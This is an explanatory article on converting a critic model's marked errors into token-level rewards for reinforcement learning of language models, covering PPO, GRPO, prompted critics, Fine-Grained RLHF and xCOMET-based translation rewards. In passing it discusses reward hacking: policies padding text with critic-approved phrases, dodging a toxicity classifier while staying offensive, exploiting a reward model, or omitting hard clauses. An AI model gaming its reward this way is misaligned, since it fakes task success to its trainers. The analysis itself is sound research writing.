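# Turning a critic model's marked errors into token- and span-level rewards

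## How a marked error becomes a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output: the model writes answers, a scoring program or another model rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Most setups give each answer a single number. If a ten-sentence answer has one wrong date, the whole answer gets a low number, with nothing to indicate which sentence contains the error.

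Human annotators can mark errors phrase by phrase, but their work is expensive, and the reward models trained on it tend to suit only one task, as Cao, Shu and colleagues noted in *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024). They used a second language model, the critic, to do the marking instead. During training, the critic reads each answer and marks the parts that earned or lost reward, and the training procedure turns the marks into rewards and penalties on those parts. Other groups have applied the same idea to translation, mathematics, factual answers, program code and instruction following.

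### Text as a series of choices

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything written so far, and samples one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the sampled tokens' probabilities. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward scheme, in which a reward model gives one number, the sequence-level reward, when the policy ends its answer, and every earlier choice earns zero.

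The algorithms in common use are policy-gradient methods. For each token that the policy drew, they compute the gradient of the log-probability of that token, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the token more likely in that context. They multiply it by a weight:

change in parameters ∝ wₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the text before it, π is the policy and wₜ is the weight. A positive weight makes the token more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so any probability a penalized token loses goes to other tokens, and the penalty alone does not determine which.

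Several quantities can serve as wₜ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the total reward of the answer, the reward from token t onward, either of these minus a baseline such as the average reward, and the advantage, which measures how much better a choice was than the policy's average choice at that point. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

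When training uses only a single sequence-level reward, every token in the answer gets the same weight. Deciding which tokens deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives a range for reasoning tasks of about 500 tokens for school-level problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. It works because a harmless phrase appears in both good and bad answers, so the updates to it roughly cancel over many samples, while a harmful phrase appears mostly in bad ones. A critic that marks the harmful phrase directly might reduce the number of samples needed.

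### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early work on training chat models from human preferences. It can take several gradient steps on the same batch of answers, and with each step the policy can move further from the version that generated them. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the answer was generated. Once this ratio has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the gradient. With a margin of 0.2, a penalized token that started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08.

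PPO also trains a value function, a network that estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. If V(sₜ) is the estimate before a token and V(sₜ₊₁) the estimate after it, the token's advantage is rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is any reward given at that token. A token that lowers the estimate gets a negative advantage even if no reward is given there. Reinforcement-learning writers have long called this network the critic, and Zhao and colleagues still do, but here "critic" always means the model that finds faults in text.

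*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value function. The paper argues that a value function is usually a model about as large as the policy, so it requires extra memory and computation, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments) and uses their average score as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to a math problem, three correct (score 1) and two wrong (score 0). The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each token gets about +0.82 in the correct answers and about −1.22 in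 the wrong ones.

If all five answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. Yet some wrong answers contain one bad step, while others are wrong almost throughout. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as a reason for marking individual steps in mathematical solutions. A critic can distinguish between such answers, which would all score the same on the final result alone.

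### From a mark to an update

Suppose the policy answers a prompt with "The old bridge opened in March 1931 after long delays", but the bridge actually opened in May 1932. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. The training program passes the sentence to the critic with a description of the errors to look for. Cao and colleagues also include a few worked examples and, optionally, the answer's score, because they want the critic's judgments to agree with that score.

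The critic has to reply in a form that a program can read. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the critic writes a short critique and then a structured list of good and poor phrases copied from the answer. Xie and colleagues' critic gives the numbers of the wrong reasoning steps. Both kinds of reply are text, but the update needs token positions. A program finds each copied phrase in the answer and works out which tokens cover it, such as tokens 6 and 7 for "March 1931". The search fails if the critic misquotes the answer, and it is ambiguous if the phrase occurs twice. Step numbers avoid both problems but can identify only whole steps. Marks can also overlap. *BALTO* (2026), a method for reducing invented facts, counts a token as unsupported if it belongs to both a supported and an unsupported claim.

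The program then converts the marks into numbers. A common scheme gives −1 to each token in a faulty span, 0 to unmarked tokens and sometimes +1 to tokens in a span that the critic approved. If there is also an outcome reward, such as a check of the final answer, the program combines it with these token rewards. Cao and colleagues add the outcome reward at the last token, keep the critic's rewards on the tokens it marked, and weight the two with adjustable coefficients. *CAPO* gives every token the outcome score, then subtracts a penalty from the tokens in wrong steps. PPO or GRPO then updates the policy, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before training.

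### The choices that separate the methods

The critic can be a large general model that researchers prompt without further training, a smaller model trained for the job, or the same model as the policy. Cao and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 as the critic of a much smaller policy, and also tried Llama 2 as both critic and policy. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter critic on annotations from GPT-4o. Prompted critics became attractive partly because earlier models trained to score reasoning steps had worked poorly. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) reports that these models were inaccurate and led to reward hacking (the policy raising its measured reward without doing the task better), and that interest in them declined once plain outcome rewards gave strong results. Prompting avoids the training, but a prompted critic must still run on every answer and can still be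 wrong.

The width of a span determines how much correct text is penalized along with the error. If a policy writes that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, *BALTO* penalizes only the tokens of "11.4%". *CAPO* penalizes every token of a wrong reasoning step, including any correct algebra in it. Narrow spans penalize less correct text, but the critic must place them more precisely, since a mark one phrase too early misses the error. The standard form of GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer, so the same two marked tokens have a hundred times less weight in a 1,000-token answer than in a 10-token one.

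Some methods reward correct text, and others only penalize errors. Rewarding correct text gives the policy something to move toward, which penalties alone do not. But if each approved token adds a fixed reward, the policy can increase its total simply by writing more text that the critic will approve.

Methods also differ in whether they use the critic's number as a reward or as an advantage. The difference is easy to overlook because the number may be −1 on the same tokens in both cases. The algorithm still has to turn token rewards into weights, normally by summing the rewards from each token onward, whereas a token advantage is already the weight wₜ. Zhang lists this choice among the things that anyone proposing a credit-assignment method should declare.

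### One error in ten tokens

In the sentence about the bridge, the critic has marked tokens 6 and 7, and each receives a reward of −1. For now, the example has no outcome reward, no value function and no discounting, which would shrink rewards that lie further ahead. Language-model training usually omits discounting because the score applies to the whole answer. Under these assumptions, the same two marks can produce three sets of weights.

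| Tokens | One score for the answer | Token rewards, summed onward | Direct advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: "The old bridge opened in" | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 6: "March" | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 7: "1931" | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 8–10: "after long delays" | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With one score, each of the ten tokens gets the full penalty of −2. With summed token rewards, tokens 1 to 6 get −2 because both penalties fall on or after each of them. Token 7 gets −1, and the last three get 0. With direct advantages, only the tokens in the wrong date lose probability.

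Summed rewards don't penalize the text after the error, but they still penalize the text before it. Less than a quarter of the negative weight in that column falls on "March 1931", only slightly more than the fifth that falls there with a single score. How much the marks help depends on where the error is. If the error had been in tokens 1 and 2, summing would have given the other eight tokens no penalty. If it had been in tokens 9 and 10, the weights would have been nearly the same as with one score for the answer.

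Summing is still reasonable because a token can affect only what comes after it, and an early token may have led the policy into the error. GRPO's variant for step-by-step rewards gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that end at or after it. *DeepSeekMath* reports that this variant did better than GRPO with outcome rewards alone in a comparison using a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks. Rewards for single steps can apparently help even when some of the penalty for an error falls on earlier tokens.

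### What a value function corrects

A value function can distinguish the early tokens that led to the error from those that merely came before it. Suppose the policy gets this date wrong half the time whatever it writes in the first five tokens, and that "1931" always follows "March". The expected future reward is then −1 at every point before token 6, because a penalty of 2 occurs half the time. Tokens 1 to 5 earn no reward and leave this estimate unchanged, so each has an advantage of 0 + (−1) − (−1) = 0. "March" gets a reward of −1, with another −1 to follow, so its advantage is −1 + (−1) − (−1) = −1. The value function already predicted the −1 at "1931", so the advantage there is 0. The only token with a negative advantage is therefore "March", where the policy went wrong.

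The result is different if the policy could have avoided giving a date. Suppose that at token 5 it writes "in" half the time and "after long delays" otherwise. The expected reward before token 5 is then −0.5, since only a quarter of the answers end up with a wrong date. Writing "in" lowers the expected reward to −1, so "in" gets an advantage of −0.5. The policy becomes slightly less likely to offer a date that it often gets wrong. Direct advantages on tokens 6 and 7 cannot have this effect, because the critic found nothing wrong with "in".

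These figures assume an accurate value function and an advantage that looks only one token ahead. PPO implementations usually combine the differences over many tokens, with a parameter λ that sets how quickly the weight on later ones falls. At λ = 1, the advantage is the full sum of later rewards minus the estimate, which in the first version of the example is −2 − (−1) = −1 for all of tokens 1 to 5. The early text is therefore penalized again, by half as much as before. This penalty cancels only on average, because answers that begin the same way and get the date right put +1 on those tokens. At λ = 0.95, which Wang and colleagues treat as typical, token 1 still gets about −0.77. A lower λ spreads less of the penalty to earlier tokens but relies more on the value function's estimates. Xie and colleagues consider those estimates unreliable for language models and don't use them.

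### What direct advantages assume

Using the critic's number directly as an advantage is simple and keeps the penalty where the critic put it, but it assumes that the number measures how much a token changed the result. Some scores are designed to measure this. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) scores a search step by how much an estimated value changes from before the step to after it, and for that reason adds the score directly to GRPO's outcome advantage. A critic that judges correctness measures something different, since the rest of the solution may never use a wrong step, and a correct sentence may make a bad result more likely. Zhang therefore treats such judgments as proxies for credit unless someone has checked them against what happens when the policy continues from the same point.

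Normalization can turn a reward of zero into a positive advantage. *CAPO* takes each token's reward, subtracts the average over all tokens in the group of answers, and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantage. If the ten tokens about the bridge were the entire group, the average would be −0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The two marked tokens would then get −2 each and the other eight +0.5 each. The update would make those eight tokens more likely, including any errors the critic missed.

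An outcome reward changes the weights again. Suppose the answer earns +1 for being acceptable overall, and there is no normalization. If the program adds this reward at the last token and sums rewards from each token onward, tokens 1 to 6 get −1, "1931" gets 0 and the last three tokens get +1. If it instead gives every token an advantage of +1 and subtracts the critic's penalty, the eight unmarked tokens get +1 and the marked tokens get 0. In this second case, a penalty of 1 only keeps the update from reinforcing the error, and the penalty must be larger to make the wrong date less likely.

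## A prompted critic for sentiment, toxicity and summaries

The prompted critic's direct predecessor is Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which relied on people to mark errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues paid workers to read paragraph-length answers that a model had written from a few supplied passages. The workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text and facts that the passages did not support, and noted any missing information.

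People cannot read every answer a policy writes during training, so Wu and colleagues trained three reward models to imitate the marks, one for each kind of error. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on which sentence or clause contained it, so the reward models use these larger units. The relevance model scores the text between commas, the factuality model scores sentences, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The relevance and factuality models each give +1 or −1 at the last token of a unit.

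The factuality model found no error in 74.9% of sentences before reinforcement learning. This share rose to 78.1% with training on one preference score per answer, and to 81.6% with the three reward models. Human readers also found fewer factual errors with the three models. They preferred the overall quality of these answers in 30.5% of comparisons and that of the single-score answers in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. All three models were needed; without the relevance model, the average answer grew from about 102 tokens to 179 because the policy copied long stretches of the passages.

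This comparison changes the kind of feedback as well as its location. Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment comes closer to testing location alone. GPT-2 Large continued sentences from the web, and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward for the whole continuation. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity score that the sentence caused. These rewards sum to the starting score minus the final score, so both policies were trained toward the same objective, apart from a constant. The most toxic of four continuations scored 0.130 on average with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, and the second policy's text was also more fluent. The sentence rewards contained no human marks and no extra information about the finished text, so the gain most likely came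 from placing each reward closer to the text that caused it.

Marking the errors in one answer took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65, or about $4,700 for the roughly 2,800 answers used to train the reward models. That is no more than comparing whole answers required, but each new task needs its own error definitions, marks and reward models. Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether a model such as GPT-4 could provide the marks instead.

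### A prompt instead of annotators

*DRLC* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, replaced both the workers and the trained reward models with a prompt to GPT-3.5. The method was later renamed RELC. The prompt contains a task description, three worked examples and the steps an annotator should follow. A researcher can change the task by rewriting the prompt. The critic can mark a phrase instead of a whole sentence, and is prompted to mark the shortest span that contains the problem.

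The worked examples in the prompts largely define what counts as a negative or toxic span. In the sentiment prompt, one example is "I didn't enjoy the book because the story was quite boring", with "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring" as the negative spans. The toxicity prompt includes a sentence about a cab driver who drives away yelling a death threat, and the example answer marks "yelling" as well as the threat. A critic that follows this example will penalize text that only reports abuse, as well as text that is abusive.

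The sentiment critic marks both positive and negative spans, worth +1 and −1 per token, while the toxicity and summary critics are prompted to mark only faults. The summary prompt also includes the source text, the outcome reward rescaled to a ten-point score, and an instruction to mark fewer segments when that score is high. This makes the critic's task closer to credit assignment, because it has to find the parts that explain a score it has been given.

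The program combines the marks with the outcome reward, which has a weight of 1 in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues first listed a critic weight of 0.2 for all three, but the revised settings are 0.2 for sentiment, 0.5 for toxicity and 0.1 for summaries.

At a weight of 0.2, the marks are small next to the outcome reward. Suppose each word is one token, and the policy wrote the sentence about the boring book and received an outcome reward of −2. The four marked words would add −0.8 in total. The sum of rewards from each word onward would run from −2.8 at the start of the sentence to −2.2 at "boring", so every word would still get a large penalty before PPO subtracted its value estimates. The marks help mainly by giving the value function something to learn from before the end of the text.

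### Film reviews with a positive ending

In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from their first 4 to 10 tokens, adding up to 20 more. A classifier trained on film reviews supplied the outcome reward, which was higher for more positive text. Cao and colleagues trained one policy with PPO alone and another with PPO and the critic's marks, each for one pass through 25,000 reviews. The policy trained with the marks learned faster and leveled off at a higher reward.

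The test used different prompts and a different classifier from training, so exploiting the training classifier's quirks would have helped a policy less. The hardest set contained 2,500 openings for which all 25 of GPT-2 Large's continuations were negative. The critic-trained policy continued these positively just over 59% of the time, against 43.13% for PPO. On neutral openings, both policies produced positive continuations about 95% of the time. The critic-trained policy's text was also more fluent than PPO's, as measured by how well a larger model could predict it, but less varied, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.76 against 0.80. The reward of +1 for every positive token may have reduced variety, since a policy can earn it repeatedly with the same few phrases.

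The PPO score in this comparison comes from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), where PPO was a baseline trained with the test classifier as its reward and prompts from the same web collection as the test. Both choices should have helped PPO, which makes the critic-trained policy's higher score more impressive. But the two groups chose their training settings separately, so we can't tell how many of the 16 points are due to the marks. The learning curves are better evidence of the marks' effect because Cao and colleagues produced both with the same data and outcome reward.

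### Toxic continuations

The toxicity task used the same collection of web sentences as Wu and colleagues' experiment, and the outcome reward again came from Perspective. The policy wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. When it was trained with the critic's marks, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among the 25 was 0.7%, compared with 4.4% for PPO and 52% for GPT-2 Large before this training. The most toxic continuation scored 0.133 on average, compared with 0.218 for PPO, and the text was as varied as PPO's and more fluent.

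These PPO figures also come from Lu and colleagues, who queried Perspective between January and May 2022. Perspective is an online service whose scores can change when Google updates the classifier. Lu and colleagues trained on all 85,000 prompts, while Cao and colleagues dropped the milder ones to save time and so trained their policy mostly on prompts that tend to draw toxic replies.

Unlike the sentiment test, the toxicity test used the same classifier as training, Perspective. A policy could lower its toxicity score by avoiding words that raise it while still writing something offensive. The critic's marks offer some protection because its prompt also defines subtle bias as toxic, but the test could not detect this problem.

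### Summaries and the score used to judge them

Summaries were the hardest of the three tasks to evaluate. Cao and colleagues first trained the policy, again GPT-2 Large, on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning for one pass through 30,000 posts. The outcome reward came from a six-billion-parameter model trained on 92,000 human comparisons between summaries. They ran PPO themselves for this task, so the comparison with the critic is direct.

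The average preference score was 2.34 before reinforcement learning, 3.25 with PPO and about 3.9 with the critic's marks. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell from 34.78 to 30.81 with PPO and to 27.39 with the critic. Cao and colleagues put little weight on the drop, because earlier work had found that preference scores agree with human judgments better than ROUGE, which can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference.

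However, the preference score comes from the same kind of model that supplied the reward. A policy that exploited that model's weaknesses would also get a high preference score, and its summaries might also become less like the human ones. The two measures therefore can't distinguish such a policy from one that had learned to write better summaries in its own words.

In an evaluation of 200 samples, five annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coverage of the original post, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.65 and 0.74 on the four questions. The ratings supported the improvement with the critic, so at least some of the higher preference score reflects summaries that people found better. A sample of this size would reveal widespread exploitation of the reward model, but it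 could miss a fault that appears in one summary in a hundred.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues replaced the preference reward with ROUGE-1 and trained the smaller GPT-2 Medium. Adding the critic's marks did not noticeably speed up learning as measured by ROUGE, but the preference score, which was no longer part of the reward, rose considerably faster than with PPO alone. If the marks had only shown which words were responsible for the ROUGE score, ROUGE should have risen faster instead. GPT-3.5 seems to have marked what it judged to be poor writing, whatever score it was given, and its judgments seem to have been closer to those of the human raters than to ROUGE.

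### The policy as its own critic

GPT-3.5 was far more capable than GPT-2, so the policy may have improved because it was learning from a stronger model. Cao and colleagues describe the process as a form of distillation, the transfer of knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one. To test whether marks help without a stronger critic, they used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as both policy and critic. They trained only a small set of parameters added to the policy and left the critic unchanged.

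On the toxicity test, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 17.6% for the original model, 10.2% after PPO and 3.9% after PPO with the model's own marks. Both trained versions produced text about as varied as the original's. The model also learned faster with the marks on both the toxicity and the sentiment task. Cao and colleagues also trained the PPO version, so the drop from 10.2% to 3.9% is stronger evidence than the proportionally larger drop from 4.4% to 0.7% with GPT-2.

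They also tried prompting Llama 2 to avoid toxic content, with a definition and a few examples of harmless continuations. This lowered the figure to 7.0%, further than PPO did, but the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.70 to 0.52. Llama 2 could evidently recognize and avoid much of the toxic language it was producing. Training it on its own marks made it do so without a special prompt and without reducing variety.

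### Random marks and equal compute

The benefit of training with a critic depends on which tokens the critic marks, not just on receiving rewards throughout the text. Cao and colleagues marked random tokens at the same density as the critic and found no gain.

Having the critic read every output also slows training. With GPT-3.5 as the critic, training took 2.3 times as long as plain PPO, partly because of delays and limits on OpenAI's service. It took twice as long when Llama 2 marked its own text. Plain PPO could use that extra time to generate and learn from more text, so Cao and colleagues compared the methods at equal compute as well as at equal numbers of training samples. The version with the critic still did better at equal compute.

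The two controls and the self-critique results are good evidence that the critic's choice of tokens matters. They don't show whether the marks help by identifying which words earned the outcome reward or by adding a judgment that the outcome reward didn't contain, as apparently happened in the ROUGE experiment. An added judgment changes the goal of training, because two summaries with the same outcome reward can then have different total rewards if the critic finds more faults in one of them.

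*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same first author, removed the second possibility by dropping the critic. It divides the reward model's score among the parts of an answer using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a payoff among players. The program blanks out different combinations of phrases, scores what is left with the reward model, and credits each phrase with the average change its presence makes. The shares add up to the original score, so every complete answer keeps the same total reward and the best possible policy stays the same.

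On Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached an average reward of 4.35, compared with 1.60 when it received the whole score at the end. Spreading the score evenly over all tokens gave only 1.68, in line with the random-mark control. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the Shapley version's summaries to those from standard training 61.2% of the time. Knowing which phrases earned the score can therefore produce a large gain without any outside judgment of the text.

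A critic is still useful where this division fails. The division requires the reward model to give meaningful scores to text with parts missing, and *SCAR* notes that a rule that checks only the final answer to a math problem cannot do that. A language model can read the working and point to the wrong step, but its marks are only as reliable as its understanding of the problem.

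## Error severity as a token reward in machine translation

Cao and colleagues used a few worked examples in a prompt to define what counts as an error. Translation researchers already had detailed rules for this and a large public collection of marked translations, because professional evaluators highlight each faulty phrase, name the type of error and grade its severity. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework first published in 2014, standardized this procedure. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems, has used MQM to judge the entries since 2021.

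### How translators grade errors

*Error Span Annotation* (2024) includes the short MQM definitions that annotators see. A minor error is a spot where the style, grammar or word choice could be better. A major error seriously changes the meaning, or makes the text hard to read or less usable. Annotators can also mark a special "missing" word when the translation leaves something out.

Each grade carries a penalty, and a translation's score is the sum of its penalties. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, lists defaults of 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for the most severe grade. Research groups have changed the top of this scale. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) dropped the "critical" grade because distinguishing it from "major" seemed too subjective, and reserved 25 for text too garbled to mark phrase by phrase. The translation company Unbabel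 kept the critical grade with a penalty of 10, according to *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022).

In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) report that even trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how severe it is. They attribute the disagreement to the ambiguity of language rather than poor training.

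### A critic trained on the marks

In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict these marks, first on about a million translations with a single human score each, and then on 176,000 with MQM marks. Critical errors are rare in the human data, so the training set also includes artificial ones, such as phrases repeated up to ten times and unrelated sentences. xCOMET takes a translation along with the source text, a human reference translation or both, and labels each subword token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Because it labels positions directly, it cannot misquote the translation as a prompted critic can.

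xCOMET often disagrees with human annotators about where the errors are. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marks that are right with the share of errors found, was 0.27 for the 3.5-billion-parameter version and 0.28 for a larger one, while GPT-4 scored 0.26. In a newer English–Russian test from *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), the larger xCOMET found 18% of the errors an expert had marked, and 36% of its own marks matched one of those errors. A second expert found 47% of them, and 44% of that expert's marks matched.

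xCOMET does much better on blatant errors. When Guerreiro and colleagues inserted wrong numbers, false negations and similar faults into clean Chinese–English translations, the smaller version overlooked at most 5% of any type. That test counted a mark anywhere in the sentence as a success, however, and a token reward also needs the mark to be in the right place.

### From grades to token rewards

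Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used the smaller xCOMET as a critic in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. A severity map assigns a number to each grade of error, and every word in a marked span gets that span's number. xCOMET and the policy split words into tokens differently, so the program finds the word boundaries and gives every token in a word the same reward.

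Suppose the policy translates the German "Der Mietvertrag endet im März" ("The rental contract ends in March") as "The rental treaty ends in May". xCOMET marks "treaty" as a minor error and "May" as a major one, and the policy's vocabulary splits "treaty" into two tokens. The table shows the rewards under the MQM penalties and under the map that Ramos and colleagues designed.

| Token | Grade | MQM penalties | Ramos and colleagues' map |
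|---|---|---|---|
| "The", "rental", "ends", "in" | correct | 0 each | 8 each |
| "trea" | minor | −1 | 4 |
| "ty" | minor | −1 | 4 |
| "May" | major | −5 | 2 |

With the MQM penalties, the token rewards add up to −7, while a human evaluator would deduct only 6. MQM applies a penalty once per error, but the token rewards repeat it for every token in the error, so a five-token minor error lowers the total as much as a one-token major error.

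xCOMET labels only the words in the translation, so a clause that the policy omits has no tokens to penalize. If correct words get a reward of 0, skipping a difficult clause can raise the total reward. Under the positive map, the policy loses 8 for every correct token it omits, but gains at least 1 for every token it adds, even one marked as a critical error.

### One score or a reward for each token

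Ramos and colleagues trained three models: NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion parameters; Tower, a seven-billion-parameter language model specialized for translation; and Gemma 2, a general language model with nine billion. They fine-tuned each on human translations and then applied PPO. One version received a reward for each token, while another received a single score per translation, a weighted average of the same severity marks. The table gives the results on COMET-22, a learned metric that compares a translation with the source and a human reference.

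| Model and test | Fine-tuning only | One score from the marks | Token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–German, 2018 | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, German–English, 2018 | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB, English–French, 2017 | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French–English, 2017 | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| NLLB, English–German, 2024 | 65.20 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| Tower, English–German, 2024 | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
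| Gemma 2, English–German, 2024 | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Token rewards did better in every row, by 0.15 to 2.25 points. Both versions used the same critic's marks, so most of the difference probably comes from where the reward is applied, as in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment. However, the two objectives also treat length differently, since a sum of token rewards grows with the length of the translation and an average does not.

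Frequent rewards alone were not enough to improve translation much. Ramos and colleagues also derived token rewards from BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and NLLB's COMET-22 scores stayed within 0.3 points of those from fine-tuning only. BLEU is much faster to compute, at about 224,000 tokens per second against 764 for xCOMET, but it can't distinguish a wrong word from a good synonym.

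The gain also depended on the algorithm. On English–French, token rewards beat the single score from the marks by 1.09 points with PPO and by 0.17 with REINFORCE. REINFORCE is an older policy-gradient method that multiplies each token's gradient by its reward and has no value function or limit on update size. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's limits on how far the policy can move. PPO's value function may also have helped, because their version of REINFORCE in effect uses the token rewards directly as advantages.

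With PPO, the average reward also rose more steadily with token-level rewards. Ramos and colleagues describe this as greater stability, but caution that the two reward scales are not directly comparable, partly because the two versions clip rewards differently.

### Why the standard penalties did not work

Ramos and colleagues compared five severity maps for NLLB on English–French. Fine-tuning alone scored 86.01 on COMET-22 and 45.63 on BLEU.

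| Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 | 46.58 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 | 45.68 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 | 45.89 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 | 45.44 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 | 41.47 |

On COMET-22, only the map with values of 8, 4, 2 and 1 beat fine-tuning. The MQM penalties, which translators chose for judging finished text, barely changed the model's score. Ramos and colleagues conclude that rewards should change gradually from one grade to the next, because abrupt jumps can make training unstable. That fits the poor result for the map that starts at 25, but not the result for the map from −1 to −8, which also doubles at each step but didn't help.

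The all-positive map rewards even critical errors. If the program used these numbers directly as token weights, only the differences between them would matter on average, because probability gained by one token must come from others. Subtracting 8 from every grade gives 0, −4, −6 and −7. Adding 1 to each grade in the map from −1 to −8 gives 0, −1, −3 and −7. The successful all-positive map therefore penalizes minor errors much more. Guerreiro and colleagues note that human MQM data often contains few or no major or critical errors, so a map that barely penalizes minor ones gives the policy little to learn from in most sentences.

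Because PPO adds up later rewards, the overall level of the reward values can also favor longer or shorter translations. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the five maps do not separate their effects. The comparison also used the same test set as the main English–French result, so choosing the best map may have inflated that result. The German results don't have this problem.

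### When the critic is also the judge

xCOMET was both the source of the rewards and one of the metrics in the evaluation, so its scores have the same weakness as the preference scores for Cao and colleagues' summaries. Using other metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this problem by having a metric choose the best of 20 candidate translations. When COMET-22 chose English–Chinese translations, its own score rose from 87.22 to 88.38 and most other learned metrics also improved. BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21, and chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Learned metrics tend to share training data and designs, so their agreement can overstate an improvement. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning and expected weaker effects when a metric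 influences training than when it selects the output.

Ramos and colleagues report mixed word-overlap scores. For NLLB on the 2018 English–German test, token rewards lowered BLEU from 43.07 to 42.63 compared with fine-tuning, while all four learned metrics rose. On English–French, chrF dropped from 67.59 to 60.07 even though BLEU rose by almost a point. They suggest that training on tokens reduced character-level accuracy. But chrF was between 59.7 and 60.7 under all five severity maps, including the one that lowered BLEU by four points. Because the drop hardly depends on the rewards, it may come from a difference in how the scores were computed. On the 2024 test, BLEU and chrF rose along with the learned metrics for all three models, which is harder to explain as exploitation of xCOMET.

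On French–English, xCOMET's own score was slightly lower with token rewards (95.27) than after fine-tuning (95.34), although the paper states that token rewards scored higher on every learned metric.

Human ratings, the best check on the method, support it only in part. Two professional translators rated 200 English–German sentences from the 2018 test on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 66.9 and 56.1 for NLLB trained with token rewards, and 66.8 and 57.6 for NLLB trained with xCOMET's ordinary sentence score. COMET-22 had scored the token version about a point higher, but the translators saw no overall difference. In a second evaluation, with Tower on the 2024 test, token rewards averaged 82.6, 2.3 points above the sentence reward. The lead was larger for longer texts, where a single score gives the least information about any one word.

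### Human marks without reinforcement learning

The error marks that trained xCOMET can also train a translation model directly. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Training with Annotations. The training data was about 59,000 translations that other systems had submitted to WMT. Professional translators had already marked the errors, so no critic had to run during training.

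The method uses ordinary fine-tuning to make the text before the first error more likely. An "unlikelihood" loss makes each marked span less likely, with a weight of 0.1, 1 or 5 depending on the error's severity. The method ignores correct text after the first error because that text continues a sentence that the model should no longer produce. There is less reason to ignore such text in reinforcement learning, since the policy produced the error itself and may produce it again.

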